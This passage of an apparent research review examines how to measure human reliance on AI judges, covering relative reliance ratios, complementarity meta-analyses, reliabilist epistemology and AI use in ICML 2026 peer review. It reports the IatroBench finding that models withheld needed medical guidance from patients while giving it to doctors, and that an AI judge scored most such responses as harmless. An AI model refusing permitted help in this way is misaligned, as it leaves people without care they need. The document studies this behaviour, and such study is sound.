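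Schemmer and colleagues take the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous, because people who rarely change their minds get a high score even if they can't tell right advice from wrong. Without highlighting, participants switched about 30% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their own answer in both cases. With highlighting, the figures were 39% and 31%, so highlighting may have made them slightly more selective.

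### Following too often, or at the wrong times

Reviewers can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely. They can also follow it about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems.

They argue that the usual definitions lead to contradictory diagnoses. When a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, it seems the person should have followed the AI more. But researchers who examine the individual mistakes in such teams often find that most come from accepting bad advice, which looks like over-reliance.

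Guo and colleagues define a person's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's verdict. The reviewer in the example did so in 28 + 12 = 40 of 70 disagreements, or 57%. Guo and colleagues compare this level with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both verdicts and always picks the verdict more likely to be right. If the ideal decision-maker could always tell which verdict was right, it would also side with the AI in 40 of the 70 disagreements. By this definition, the reviewer neither over-relies nor under-relies, despite wrongly accepting the AI's verdict 12 times and wrongly rejecting it 12 times.

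The next step is to work out what each problem costs, using four scores.

- The *baseline*, 75%, is the better of always following the AI and always ignoring it.
- The *benchmark*, 90%, is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the best possible score for someone with the reviewer's reliance level. It is also 90% here, because the reviewer's level is already ideal.
- The reviewer's actual score is 78%.

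*Reliance loss* is the benchmark minus the constrained benchmark, divided by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline. Here it is (90 − 90)/15, or 0. *Discrimination loss* is the constrained benchmark minus the actual score, divided by the same gap. Here it is (90 − 78)/15, or 0.8. The whole shortfall comes from the reviewer choosing the wrong answers on which to follow the AI. Telling this reviewer to trust the AI less would probably not help, but showing them where the AI tends to fail might. For a reviewer who always followed the AI, the reliance loss would be 1 and the discrimination loss 0.

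Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, and suspected that explanations failed to help because the explanations caused over-reliance. The reanalysis found that people followed the AI slightly too often, but this reduced their performance very little, and nearly all the loss came from poor discrimination. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human verdicts. Such an experiment can hardly show that people and AI work well together, however sensibly the people behave.

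The main difficulty is that the 90% benchmark assumes something in each answer reveals which verdict is right, but some of the AI's mistakes may not be detectable from the answer. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the benchmark by, in effect, using the answer key, and a lower one by grouping similar cases and learning who tends to be right in each group. If the agency's realistic benchmark were 82%, the reviewer would have gained 3 of the 7 available points rather than 3 of 15.

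Another advantage over plain accuracy is that the method can use any scoring rule. If wrongly passing an answer does more harm than wrongly failing one, the agency can give wrong passes more weight.

### Simpler measures and "readiness"

Several simpler measures are common, partly because some don't need reference labels. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the *agreement fraction* as the share of all final verdicts that match the AI's. For the reviewer, this is 170/200, or 85%. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's verdict. For pass/fail verdicts, it equals Guo and colleagues' reliance level, 57%.

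Neither measure shows whether the reviewer was right to follow the AI. A reviewer could have the same switch fraction by switching to the AI's verdict on all 30 answers where it was wrong and only 10 where it was right, and would be right on 60% of the answers instead of 78%. The same paper's *accuracy with initial disagreement* is better in this respect because it measures the share of disagreements that end in a right verdict, here 46/70 or 66%. But it doesn't show whether the mistakes came from following the AI or from ignoring it.

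For numerical scores, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which divides the change in a person's score by the difference between their first score and the AI's. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review inverts this fraction.) If a reviewer first gives an answer two out of five, sees the AI's four and settles on three, the weight is 1/2. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The measure doesn't show whether the advice was good, and it is undefined when the two scores match from the start. If it uses absolute differences, it doesn't show direction either, so a reviewer who moved from two down to one after seeing the AI's four would also get 1/2.

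Questionnaires are easier still, but people's reports of how much they rely on an AI match their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between stated reliance and following the AI's recommendations was 0.43, so stated reliance explained about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, highlighting increased relative AI reliance but barely changed reported trust.

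Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes using logs of people's behaviour over time to measure whether they are ready to work with an AI. The paper collects more than twenty measures and presents no new data. One useful addition is *regret*, the share of cases where at least one party was right at first but the final verdict is wrong. For the reviewer it is 24/200, or 12%, the gap between 78% and the 90% ceiling. Another is *changed-to-wrong*, the share of all cases where the person abandons a right verdict for a wrong one, here 12/200, or 6%. Neither measure shows whether the person could have known that the final verdict was wrong.

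Lee's *reliance slope* is more misleading. It is the rate at which people accept right verdicts minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones, and Lee treats a higher slope as better calibration. The reviewer accepts 138 of the AI's 150 right verdicts and 32 of its 50 wrong ones, so the slope is 92% − 64%, or 28 points. If the reviewer had never looked at the AI's verdicts, their own would still have matched 110 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, for a slope of 33 points. Ignoring the AI would look like better calibration than using it, although accuracy would be 8 points lower. This happens because the slope leaves out the reviewer's own first verdict.

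Another measure, *AI-help*, counts every change from a wrong first verdict to a right one as help from the AI, even if the AI was also wrong and the reviewer corrected the mistake alone. *Retention* and *transfer* compare a person's scores between sessions and between tasks, and a small difference is considered a good sign. However, a reviewer who accepted every verdict in every session would look perfectly stable. Following people over time is still sensible, because most experiments measure reliance in a single sitting. The agency could check, for example, whether a reviewer who catches the AI missing one deadline becomes more careful about deadlines in later answers.

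### Does the team beat both of its members?

Good reliance ratios don't guarantee that the procedure is worth using. Schemmer and colleagues therefore tie appropriate reliance to complementarity. If P stands for performance, such as accuracy, complementarity means that

P(team) > max(P(person), P(AI)).

The reviewer's 78% meets this condition because it is higher than both 70% and 75%. Schoeffer and colleagues use a weaker definition, which only requires the team to do better than the AI working alone.

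The team's accuracy depends on the two ratios and on how often the parties disagree. Let b be the share of cases where both are right, a the share where only the AI is right, and p the share where only the person is right. Let r be relative AI reliance and s relative self-reliance. If people keep verdicts that the AI agrees with, then

P(team) = b + ra + sp.

In the example this is 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.78. The AI alone scores b + a, so the team beats it only if sp is greater than (1 − r)a. This means the reviewer has to correct more mistakes than they introduce by rejecting the AI's correct verdicts. Here the reviewer corrects 18 and introduces 12. A lead of six answers in 200 could easily be due to chance, so the agency would need a larger sample before concluding that the reviewer improves on the AI.

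Now suppose the agency buys a better AI judge that is right 90% of the time. The AI and the reviewer are both right on 130 answers, only the AI is right on 50, only the reviewer on 10, and neither on 10. If the reviewer's ratios stay at 0.70 and 0.60, the reviewer corrects 6 of the new AI's mistakes but rejects 15 of its right verdicts. The team then scores 85.5%, which is less than the AI alone, so there is no longer complementarity even though the reviewer's behaviour, as measured by the ratios, hasn't changed.

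Schoeffer and colleagues derive a related limit for pass/fail verdicts. People can be more accurate than the AI only if they accept more than 2A − 100% of its verdicts, where A is its accuracy in per cent. They have to accept more than half if the AI is right 75% of the time, and more than 80% if it is right 90% of the time, in which case they can make few mistaken objections.

Complementarity has been uncommon in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, human–AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to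 −0.07).

Results varied widely around this average. When people were better than the AI, teams did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people alone classified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 90%. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

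The type of task mattered too. Teams' performance fell when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as reviewers do when they pass or fail an answer. They did better when creating something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, a sign that this pattern might be changing. But a later synthesis by the same team, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found much the same pattern as before. It covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI working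 alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals from the two analyses overlap, so this is not good evidence that teams have become worse.

Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, allow a comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, because most researchers didn't test the AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. A model from a different company agreed with 83% of the full-text decisions about which papers to include, and its disagreements came from papers it couldn't open.

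Teams did better in studies where people and AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, but it fits the gain Jain and colleagues got from routing. If an agency's AI judge is already better than its reviewers, the safest assumption is that having the reviewers check every verdict will make the results worse than the AI's alone, unless a test shows otherwise.

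### Limits of the measures

All the measures that separate good reliance from bad need reference labels, and a few wrong labels can change them a lot. Suppose the agency mislabelled five of the 12 answers on which the reviewer seemed to abandon a correct verdict, and the AI was right about those five. Correcting the labels raises relative self-reliance from 0.60 to 18/25, or 0.72, and relative AI reliance from 0.70 to 33/45, or 0.73, although the reviewer's behaviour hasn't changed.

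The samples are small because they leave out the 130 answers on which the first verdict matched the AI's. With 18 successes in 30 cases, the true relative self-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75. The AI may still influence reviewers when it agrees with them. A reviewer who was unsure about one of the 20 answers that both got wrong might have looked again if the AI hadn't agreed. The agency could test for this by asking some reviewers to reconsider their verdicts without seeing the AI's.

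Asking for a first verdict also changes what the agency is measuring, because people may then stick to that verdict. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real procedures never ask for one. The ratios from a two-step test may therefore not apply to reviewers who see the AI's verdict straight away. Tejeda and colleagues offer an alternative, a statistical model for inferring how people rely on an AI without asking them for a first verdict.

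Results also depend on how often the AI is right. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the AI was 86% accurate on hotel reviews in general, but the researchers chose each participant's 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half. This gave them enough wrong advice to study, but it makes participants' reluctance to follow the AI look harmless, because they scored 54% without highlighting and the AI scored 50%. If the AI had been right 86% of the time, and people's first verdicts and switching rates had stayed the same both when it was right and when it was wrong, they would have scored about 64%, 22 points below the AI. In practice, people might have noticed that the AI was usually right and followed it more, which is another reason not to apply ratios from one mix of cases to another.

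The mix of good and bad outputs also matters. If 190 of 200 answers deserve a pass, an AI judge that passes everything is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer who always follows it will score very well on relative AI reliance while missing all ten bad answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* studies how such imbalances interact with people's tendency to ignore base rates. The agency can guard against this by calculating the ratios separately for good and bad answers.

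Reliance is harder to measure in open-ended text. A reviewer who writes comments on an answer may take two of the AI's five points, reword a third and drop the others, so there is no single switch to count. Most studies of reliance have used tasks with fixed answers, and Raees and Papangelis note that text from generative AI often has no single correct version to compare with. Researchers could break the comments into separate questions, such as whether the answer states the deadline, and record the reviewer's verdict on each before and after the AI's help. That would work for points someone has thought to list, but not for a problem that neither the reviewer nor the AI raises.

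The AI can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. It might fail an answer for its tone and not notice the missing deadline. A reviewer who switches to "fail" because of the tone still counts as relying on the AI correctly, whether or not the switch was justified. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension by Morrison and colleagues that records whether the AI's explanation was correct, as well as its verdict.

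Finally, most of the evidence comes from people with little stake in the task. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices, usually crowdworkers, and seven used a simulated AI. A reviewer who has judged benefits advice for ten years may rely on an AI differently, so the agency should calculate these figures for its own staff.

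## When is anyone justified in accepting a joint verdict?

Accuracy and reliance figures describe verdicts that the agency has already checked. When a reviewer and an AI judge pass a new answer, nobody has a reference label for it yet, so an official can only ask whether the way they reached their verdict gives adequate grounds for accepting it. Philosophers have long asked the same question about eyesight and memory, and much of the recent work on AI builds on one of their answers, *reliabilism*.

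### Reliable processes

According to *process reliabilism*, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight and memory are usually reliable in this sense, while guesswork and wishful thinking aren't. Goldman allowed for some mistakes and left the required success rate vague, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it well above half.

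Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, extended the theory to computer simulations. A simulation has far more steps than anyone could check, a problem philosophers call *epistemic opacity*. If people had to check every step, nobody could be justified in believing a simulation's results. Under *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified in believing a result if the simulation that produced it is reliable, even if they can't follow how it works. The same reasoning suits an AI judge, since nobody can trace the calculations behind a score of four out of five.

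Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter and want anyone who calls a method reliable to give reasons. They describe four sources of such reasons:

- Verification checks that the program correctly implements the mathematical model, and validation compares its results with the real world.
- Robustness analysis checks whether a varied set of models gives the same result.
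- A history of successes and failures shows how the method has worked before.
- Expert knowledge helps, but it is weak by itself because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

The obvious way to validate an AI judge is to compare its verdicts with labels from people who haven't seen those verdicts. Robustness analysis is less helpful than it sounds, given how many errors Kohli's nine judges shared. Each reason for trusting the judge also needs its own support. For instance, a comparison with human labels is only as good as the labels. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

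Durán adds in *Beyond transparency* (2025) that reliability is a propensity to be right in most cases, not just a good track record. For example, an AI judge that passes every answer will have a perfect record in a week when every answer happens to be good.

### From the AI to the team

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) applies computational reliabilism to people and AI working together. The process it assesses includes the person, the AI and the protocol, which is the set of rules for how the person consults the AI and reaches a final verdict. A third party, such as a patient or a regulator, is justified in accepting the team's output as adequate for the task if this whole process is reliable. A team with a poor AI can therefore be reliable if the protocol limits the AI's influence, for example by sending doubtful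 cases to a second reviewer.

They sort the evidence of reliability into three families of indicators:

- *Performance* covers the team's accuracy, how well people correct the AI's errors, whether results stay stable, and whether they differ between groups of people.
- *Standards of the field* covers whether the task is well defined, whether the label measures the right thing, and whether the tests match the conditions of use.
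- *Institutional practice* covers training, monitoring, incident reports, the handling of updates and who is accountable.

If the agency's raters never considered deadlines, its team could look excellent on performance and still do badly by the standards of the field.

Complementarity belongs to the performance family. If a team has often achieved it, the record is strong evidence that the interaction adds something. But complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A reviewer who always accepts the verdicts of an AI that never makes a mistake is part of a reliable process, even though no team can beat that AI. And a reviewer who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time might together be right 50% of the time, which is better than either alone but no better than a coin toss.

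This makes the rarity of complementarity in experiments less worrying for anyone who receives a verdict, though it is still a problem for whoever chose the procedure. If a team is right 90% of the time and its AI alone is right 95% of the time, a citizen may be justified in accepting the team's verdict, but the agency would struggle to justify keeping the team.

Two invented examples from Ferrario and colleagues show how the families combine. Jack, a maths student, uses a free chatbot and checks its work against textbooks. He and the chatbot often correct each other, but nobody has validated the chatbot for mathematics or endorsed its use, so the pair has low reliability overall. Clarice, a forensic examiner, uses a voice-recognition tool that improves only slightly on her accuracy. She and the tool are highly reliable as a team because her lab limits the tool to validated conditions, reviews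 its reports and tests its staff.

### The reporting checklist

A patient or a citizen can't observe any of this directly, so Ferrario and colleagues propose a checklist of 14 items that a team's operators should publish. The table applies each item to the agency.

| Item | Family | What the agency would document |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Standards, practice | Which schemes the procedure covers, and which cases it must pass on |
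| Protocol | Performance, practice | Who sees what and when, and how disagreements end |
| User competence | Practice | Who may review, and which AI faults their training covers |
| Performance | Performance | Error rates for reviewers alone, the AI alone and the team |
| Complementarity | Performance | Whether the team beats both, by how much, and whether the lead lasts |
| Interaction cost | Practice | Time or money spent on reviews, audits and paperwork |
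| Efficient complementarity | Performance, practice | Whether the gain is worth the cost, and how the agency decided |
| Uncertainty | Performance, standards | How the AI's doubts reach people, and when they trigger a review |
| Validity | Standards | Why a "pass" measures what citizens need, including deadlines |
| Updates and drift | Practice | Version numbers, triggers for new tests, and notices to reviewers |
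| Monitoring and accountability | Practice | Errors found in use, audits, and who is responsible |
| Subgroup performance | Performance | Error rates by group, such as speakers of each language |
| Fairness of the target | Standards | Which definition of fairness applies, and any cost in accuracy |
| Fairness audits | Practice | How often they happen, and who corrects disparities |

*Efficient complementarity* means that the net gain, Δ − λc, is positive. Here Δ is the team's improvement over the better of its two members, c is the amount of resources the interaction uses, and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of c that the agency considers worthwhile.

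In the earlier example of 200 answers, the AI alone made 50 errors and the team made 44, so Δ is 6 errors. If each review takes two minutes, the reviews take 400 minutes in total. If the agency wants at least one error avoided per hour of review, λ is 1/60 and the net gain is 6 − 6.7, or about −0.7, so the reviews aren't worth the time. If one error per 90 minutes is enough, the net gain is about 1.6, and they are.

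Ferrario and colleagues suggest that hospitals might set a high λ because interaction is burdensome there. That reasoning seems incomplete, because errors are also serious in hospitals, which is a reason to accept more minutes of review for each error avoided and so to set a lower λ.

The checklist would be useful even to someone who rejects the philosophy, because it requires numbers that most studies of human-AI teams leave out. But nobody seems to have tested whether teams that complete it are more reliable. Ferrario and colleagues also don't weight the items, because they think the right weights depend on the setting. So two careful regulators could reach opposite conclusions from the same 14 entries.

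### What the user needs from the system

A reviewer looking at one verdict may never have seen a checklist. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) examines what a generative AI system must provide at that moment to give the user adequate grounds for relying on it. The paper takes accuracy for granted and adds three conditions, with seven sub-conditions.

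*Epistemic humility* means that the system makes its limits visible.

- It tells users what to do about a limitation ("check the deadline on the scheme's own page") and doesn't merely warn that it may be wrong.
- It keeps signalling its limits when users question an output or ask for confirmation.

*Epistemic access* means that users can inspect and challenge the grounds for an output.

- They can check that the cited evidence supports the specific claim.
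- They can see why the system selected those sources.
- They can contest an output and get it corrected.

*Resistance to epistemic injustice* means that the system treats users and affected people as knowers. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for cases such as giving people less credibility because of who they are.

- The system gives the same evidence the same weight, whatever name or other sign of identity comes with it.
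- It takes people outside privileged roles seriously as knowers who need guidance.

An answer can cite real sources without giving the reader access to evidence for its claim. Karnatak and colleagues cite a study by Magesh and others in which three legal research tools gave false or badly grounded answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited real cases that didn't support the claim. A lawyer can quickly check whether a case exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

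IatroBench, a 2026 test of whether safety training makes models withhold medical help that people need, is the case that involves all three conditions. It put 60 clinical scenarios to six models, ten times each. For 22 scenarios, researchers presented the same facts both as a patient's question and as a doctor's. The five models in this comparison gave the doctor more complete guidance. In one example, a model told a psychiatrist how to reduce a drug dose safely but gave a patient asking about the same problem a generic referral. The scenarios involved people who couldn't get ordinary care or whom it had already failed, so a referral could leave them with nothing they could do.

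Karnatak and colleagues see this mainly as a failure to treat patients as knowers, since only the speaker's professional status had changed. The refusal may also deny access, because patients can't learn from it what the model withheld or how to challenge the decision. It may lack humility too, since patients can't tell whether the model lacks the answer or is withholding it. They say that confirming these last two failures would take evidence from systems in use.

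IatroBench also shows why an agency can't rely on an AI judge to find such problems. A standard judge gave a harm score of zero to 73% of the responses that a physician had rated harmful for withholding help. Like the judges in Fox and colleagues' study, it was poor at detecting omissions.

Karnatak and colleagues consider all three conditions necessary, so a system that cites its sources perfectly but overstates its confidence fails. They warn against adding the conditions up into a single score, whereas Ferrario and colleagues let strong indicators partly compensate for weak ones.

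The stricter approach seems right for humility and access, because good citations are of little help if false confidence leads a reviewer not to open them. It is less convincing for epistemic injustice. If a system misjudges answers in one dialect, a reviewer has good reason to distrust its verdicts on that dialect, but it's not obvious why they would lack grounds for accepting an accurate verdict on something else. The best reply is that users often can't tell which outputs the bias has affected.

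### Reliable for whom, and at what stakes?

The same output can also be safe for one person to rely on and unsafe for another. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) make this objection using a rescue robot that their colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology are working on. If the robot's screen reads "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's weaknesses will be more cautious. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could mistake a contaminated laboratory for a safe one.

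Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability is a property of the whole process by which a particular kind of person forms a belief, including how that person interprets the output. Ferrario and colleagues partly answer this objection by assessing teams rather than AI systems. But they treat different qualified reviewers as part of the same process, so good average performance could hide a reviewer who misreads the AI's confidence scores.

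Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required success rate should rise with the ethical stakes. In an example they borrow, someone drives past a bank on a Friday, sees a queue, and decides to return on Saturday because they remember that the bank opens then. If a late deposit would mean a small fine, it seems fair to say the driver knows the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, the driver apparently ought to check. Some philosophers reply that the stakes affect what people should do, not what they know. The dispute makes little difference to the agency, because whichever side is right, the official needs better evidence before acting when the stakes are high.

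The agency can set a threshold for accepting a pass by comparing the harm each kind of error would do. If wrongly passing an answer does 20 times as much harm as wrongly failing one, accepting a pass does less expected harm than rejecting it only when the chance that the pass is right exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. If the two errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%.

Their third point is that responsible people need reasons they can state. Ferrario and colleagues' definition, read literally, makes a citizen justified in accepting a verdict whenever the team is reliable, even if the citizen knows nothing about it. Beddor (2026) discusses a well-known objection to reliabilism at length in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*. A man called Norman has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One morning he gets a hunch that the US president is in New York, and believes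 it. He is right, but many philosophers find his belief unjustified.

Most people can't investigate an AI system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. The certifiers would receive a "construction model", which describes the system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers foresee, and what they have done about those problems. They would also examine how well users understand the system's limits. The proposal is sensible, but no data support it, and a certificate could be out of date as soon as the system changes.

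### Two teams with the same accuracy

Suppose two teams judge the same 1,000 answers with the same AI judge, which is right on 900 of them. Reviewers on one team, the followers, accept every AI verdict, so they are also right on 900. Reviewers on the other team, the readers, each read the scheme's rules and reach a verdict before seeing the AI's.

The readers' first verdicts are right on 800 answers. If their errors are independent of the AI's, the readers and the AI are both right on 720 answers, both wrong on 20, and disagree on 260. If the readers settle 180 of these disagreements correctly, they finish with 900 right verdicts too.

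Neither team achieves complementarity, and both have the same overall accuracy. But the readers' final verdicts are right on 720 of 740 answers (97%) when they agree with the AI, and only 69% of the time when they disagree. If the same figures hold for passes alone, an official who needs 95% certainty before acting could accept the verdicts on which the readers and the AI agree, and send the rest to someone else. The followers always agree with the AI, so each of their verdicts has the same 90% chance of being right. In practice, people and AI share some errors, which would make the readers' agreement less informative than it is here.

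If an update made the AI overlook missing deadlines, the followers would repeat every new mistake, while the readers would catch some of them. Durán distinguishes a record from a propensity, and two teams with equal records can have different propensities to be right when conditions change. A reliabilist can therefore prefer the readers, but needs evidence beyond the record, such as a test with planted errors.

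Karnatak and colleagues discuss almost the same contrast, between a user who accepts a correct output after examining the evidence and one who accepts it because the interface encourages deference. They call deference "uninformed" when people accept an output because that is easiest. Yet their conditions mostly describe what the system offers. An AI judge that shows its sources and limits could meet all three conditions even for people who follow it without looking at that information. The agency would have to check separately whether reviewers use it.

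Counting the followers' agreement as proof of the AI's accuracy would be circular. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a similar case in which a driver, Roxanne, believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge indicates and that the gauge was therefore right again, so her method could never reveal a faulty gauge.

Even so, following the AI can be justified. A reviewer who knows nothing about the AI's record is in Norman's position, but one who has seen that it was right on 900 of 1,000 independently labelled answers has good reason to accept its verdicts. This fits the view Beddor favours, that justification depends partly on reliability and partly on evidence. But the agency shouldn't present the result as the work of two judges, since the reviewer's signature adds no evidence for the AI's verdict.

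### Which process is reliable?

All the accounts so far refer to "the process" behind a verdict, but every process fits many descriptions. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. Smith's process is an instance of vision, of identifying trees by the shape of their leaves, and of forming beliefs in the daytime. These types of process have different success rates, so a reliabilist has to say which one determines whether the belief is justified.

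Conee and Feldman say a solution must select the description by a principle rather than case by case, give plausible results about which beliefs are justified, and avoid bringing in another standard under a new name, such as "belief based on adequate evidence". They consider the prospects of finding one "worse than bleak".

The agency faces this problem whenever something changes. Suppose a reviewer, Ana, and a recently updated AI judge both approve an answer about housing benefit. The agency could assess their verdict in several ways.

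| Description of the process | Right verdicts | Accuracy | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any team verdict this year | 3,600 of 4,000 | 90% | 89% to 91% |
| Any team verdict since the update | 84 of 100 | 84% | 76% to 90% |
| Ana's verdicts since the update | 9 of 12 | 75% | 47% to 91% |
| Ana's verdicts on housing benefit since the update | None yet | Unknown | Unknown |

The narrower descriptions seem more relevant, but there is less evidence for them.

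Ferrario and colleagues keep the task, the protocol and the AI fixed and let qualified people vary, so the process continues when a reviewer is replaced but not when the model is. This definition is clear, but the team loses its track record with every model update. It also fits poorly with their view that complementarity is better evidence when it survives updates, which suggests that the process continues. Choosing a time period raises a similar problem. Weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were 20 years ago, and reliabilism doesn't settle which years count.

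Philosophers have offered several replies, of which James Beebe's is probably the most useful to an agency. Beebe starts with the broadest description of the procedure that produced the belief and divides it only where doing so makes a statistical difference. The agency would separate verdicts made before the update from those made after it if their accuracy differed, but it would not separate Monday's verdicts from Tuesday's if they were equally accurate.

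According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that this method may not produce a single answer, or may divide cases so finely that "reliable" just means "true". The agency can avoid dividing cases that finely by using only facts it knows before it learns the right verdict, such as the model version, the reviewer and the topic. But the method may still not produce a single answer, because small samples may support several divisions equally well.

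Jack Lyons replies that the description should include everything that causally affects how the person processes the information, such as the lighting when someone looks at a tree. This rules out irrelevant details, like the colour of the person's socks, but it makes the descriptions very narrow, which is a drawback for an agency with only 12 of Ana's verdicts.

Erik Olsson would rely on the descriptions that people naturally use, and Martin Jönsson found in experiments that people tend to agree on them. But the natural description of Ana's verdict is probably "the team checked it", which leaves out the update.

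Goldman replies that people often recognise a reliable process without being able to specify it. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can tell that her technique is reliable without knowing how she grips the ball or chooses her angle. This reply is convincing while conditions stay the same. But if Geraldine injures her wrist, the observer needs to know whether the injury affects her shooting, and a model update raises the same sort of question.

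Juan Comesaña argues that rival theories face the problem too, because they must also specify what a belief is based on. Karnatak and colleagues' account seems to have the same problem, because it takes the system's accuracy for granted, and accuracy has to be measured over some class of cases.

The agency can't tell from any of these replies exactly which row of the table to use. A cautious agency would treat each major update, change of protocol or new group of reviewers as a new process until a test suggests otherwise. It could still use the older record to decide how large that test should be. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 84%, it would need about 220 answers labelled by people who hadn't seen the team's verdicts.

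### What to check before accepting a verdict

The accounts disagree about what justification is, but they lead to a fairly consistent set of checks.

| Criterion | Measurable now? |
|---|---|
| The case is within the scope for which the agency tested the team | Yes, if the agency has written the scope down |
| This team, with this model version, has been accurate on similar cases | Yes, with a few hundred independent labels |
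| That accuracy is high enough for the stakes | Partly; the agency can measure accuracy but must decide how much each kind of error matters |
| The reviewer reached a verdict before seeing the AI's | Yes, from the system's logs |
| The cited source supports the specific claim | Yes, by reading it |
| The AI signals its limits and keeps doing so under questioning | Partly; tests exist, but there is no agreed pass mark |
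| The reviewer can challenge the AI's verdict and get an error corrected | Partly; a trial can show whether the route works, but not whether people will use it |
| The verdict stays the same when only a name or a job title changes | Yes, by changing those details and running the case again |
| The system treats the people concerned as knowers in a fuller sense | Not yet; Karnatak and colleagues consider this the least developed area |
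| Nothing specific casts doubt on this verdict | No; this needs the reviewer's judgement |

The last criterion can override a good track record. Reliabilists generally accept that new evidence can defeat a justified belief. Someone who sees a vase that looks red should reconsider if a friend says it is white and lit by a red light. Likewise, a reviewer who notices that an answer never mentions a deadline shouldn't pass it just because the team is right 97% of the time.

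A reviewer with two minutes per answer can't work through the whole table, so the agency has to establish in advance the team's accuracy, the required standard and the effect of names, and tell reviewers the results. The reviewer can then check whether the case is within scope, whether the source supports the claim and whether anything looks wrong. If the reviewer can't determine one of these, the case should go to someone who can.

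## What has joint evaluation done in scientific peer review?

Researchers have tested joint evaluation on the largest scale in scientific peer review. Reviewers score a paper and list its strengths and weaknesses, and an editor or committee then decides whether to publish it. In machine learning, the main venues are annual conferences, which receive more papers than their reviewers can comfortably read. Submissions to one of the largest, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Many reviewers have used AI to help, with or without permission. At another conference, ICLR, a detector classified about 21% of the 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026).

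Papers rarely come with a known correct verdict, since committees accept some flawed papers and reject some important ones. Most studies therefore measure whether AI changes scores, decisions or people's opinions of the reviews. Only the few studies that plant errors in papers can measure whether reviewers find them.

### The ICML 2026 experiment

In 2025, ICML prohibited reviewers from using AI. In 2026, it introduced two policies. The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, suggest points for the review or write the review. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* states that, under both policies, reviewers are "always responsible for the full content of their reviews".

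Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised comparisons among the remaining papers. In the first, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random 10% to the ban.

| Average result | Papers moved to the ban (1,686) | Papers left under the permissive policy (15,191) |
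|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
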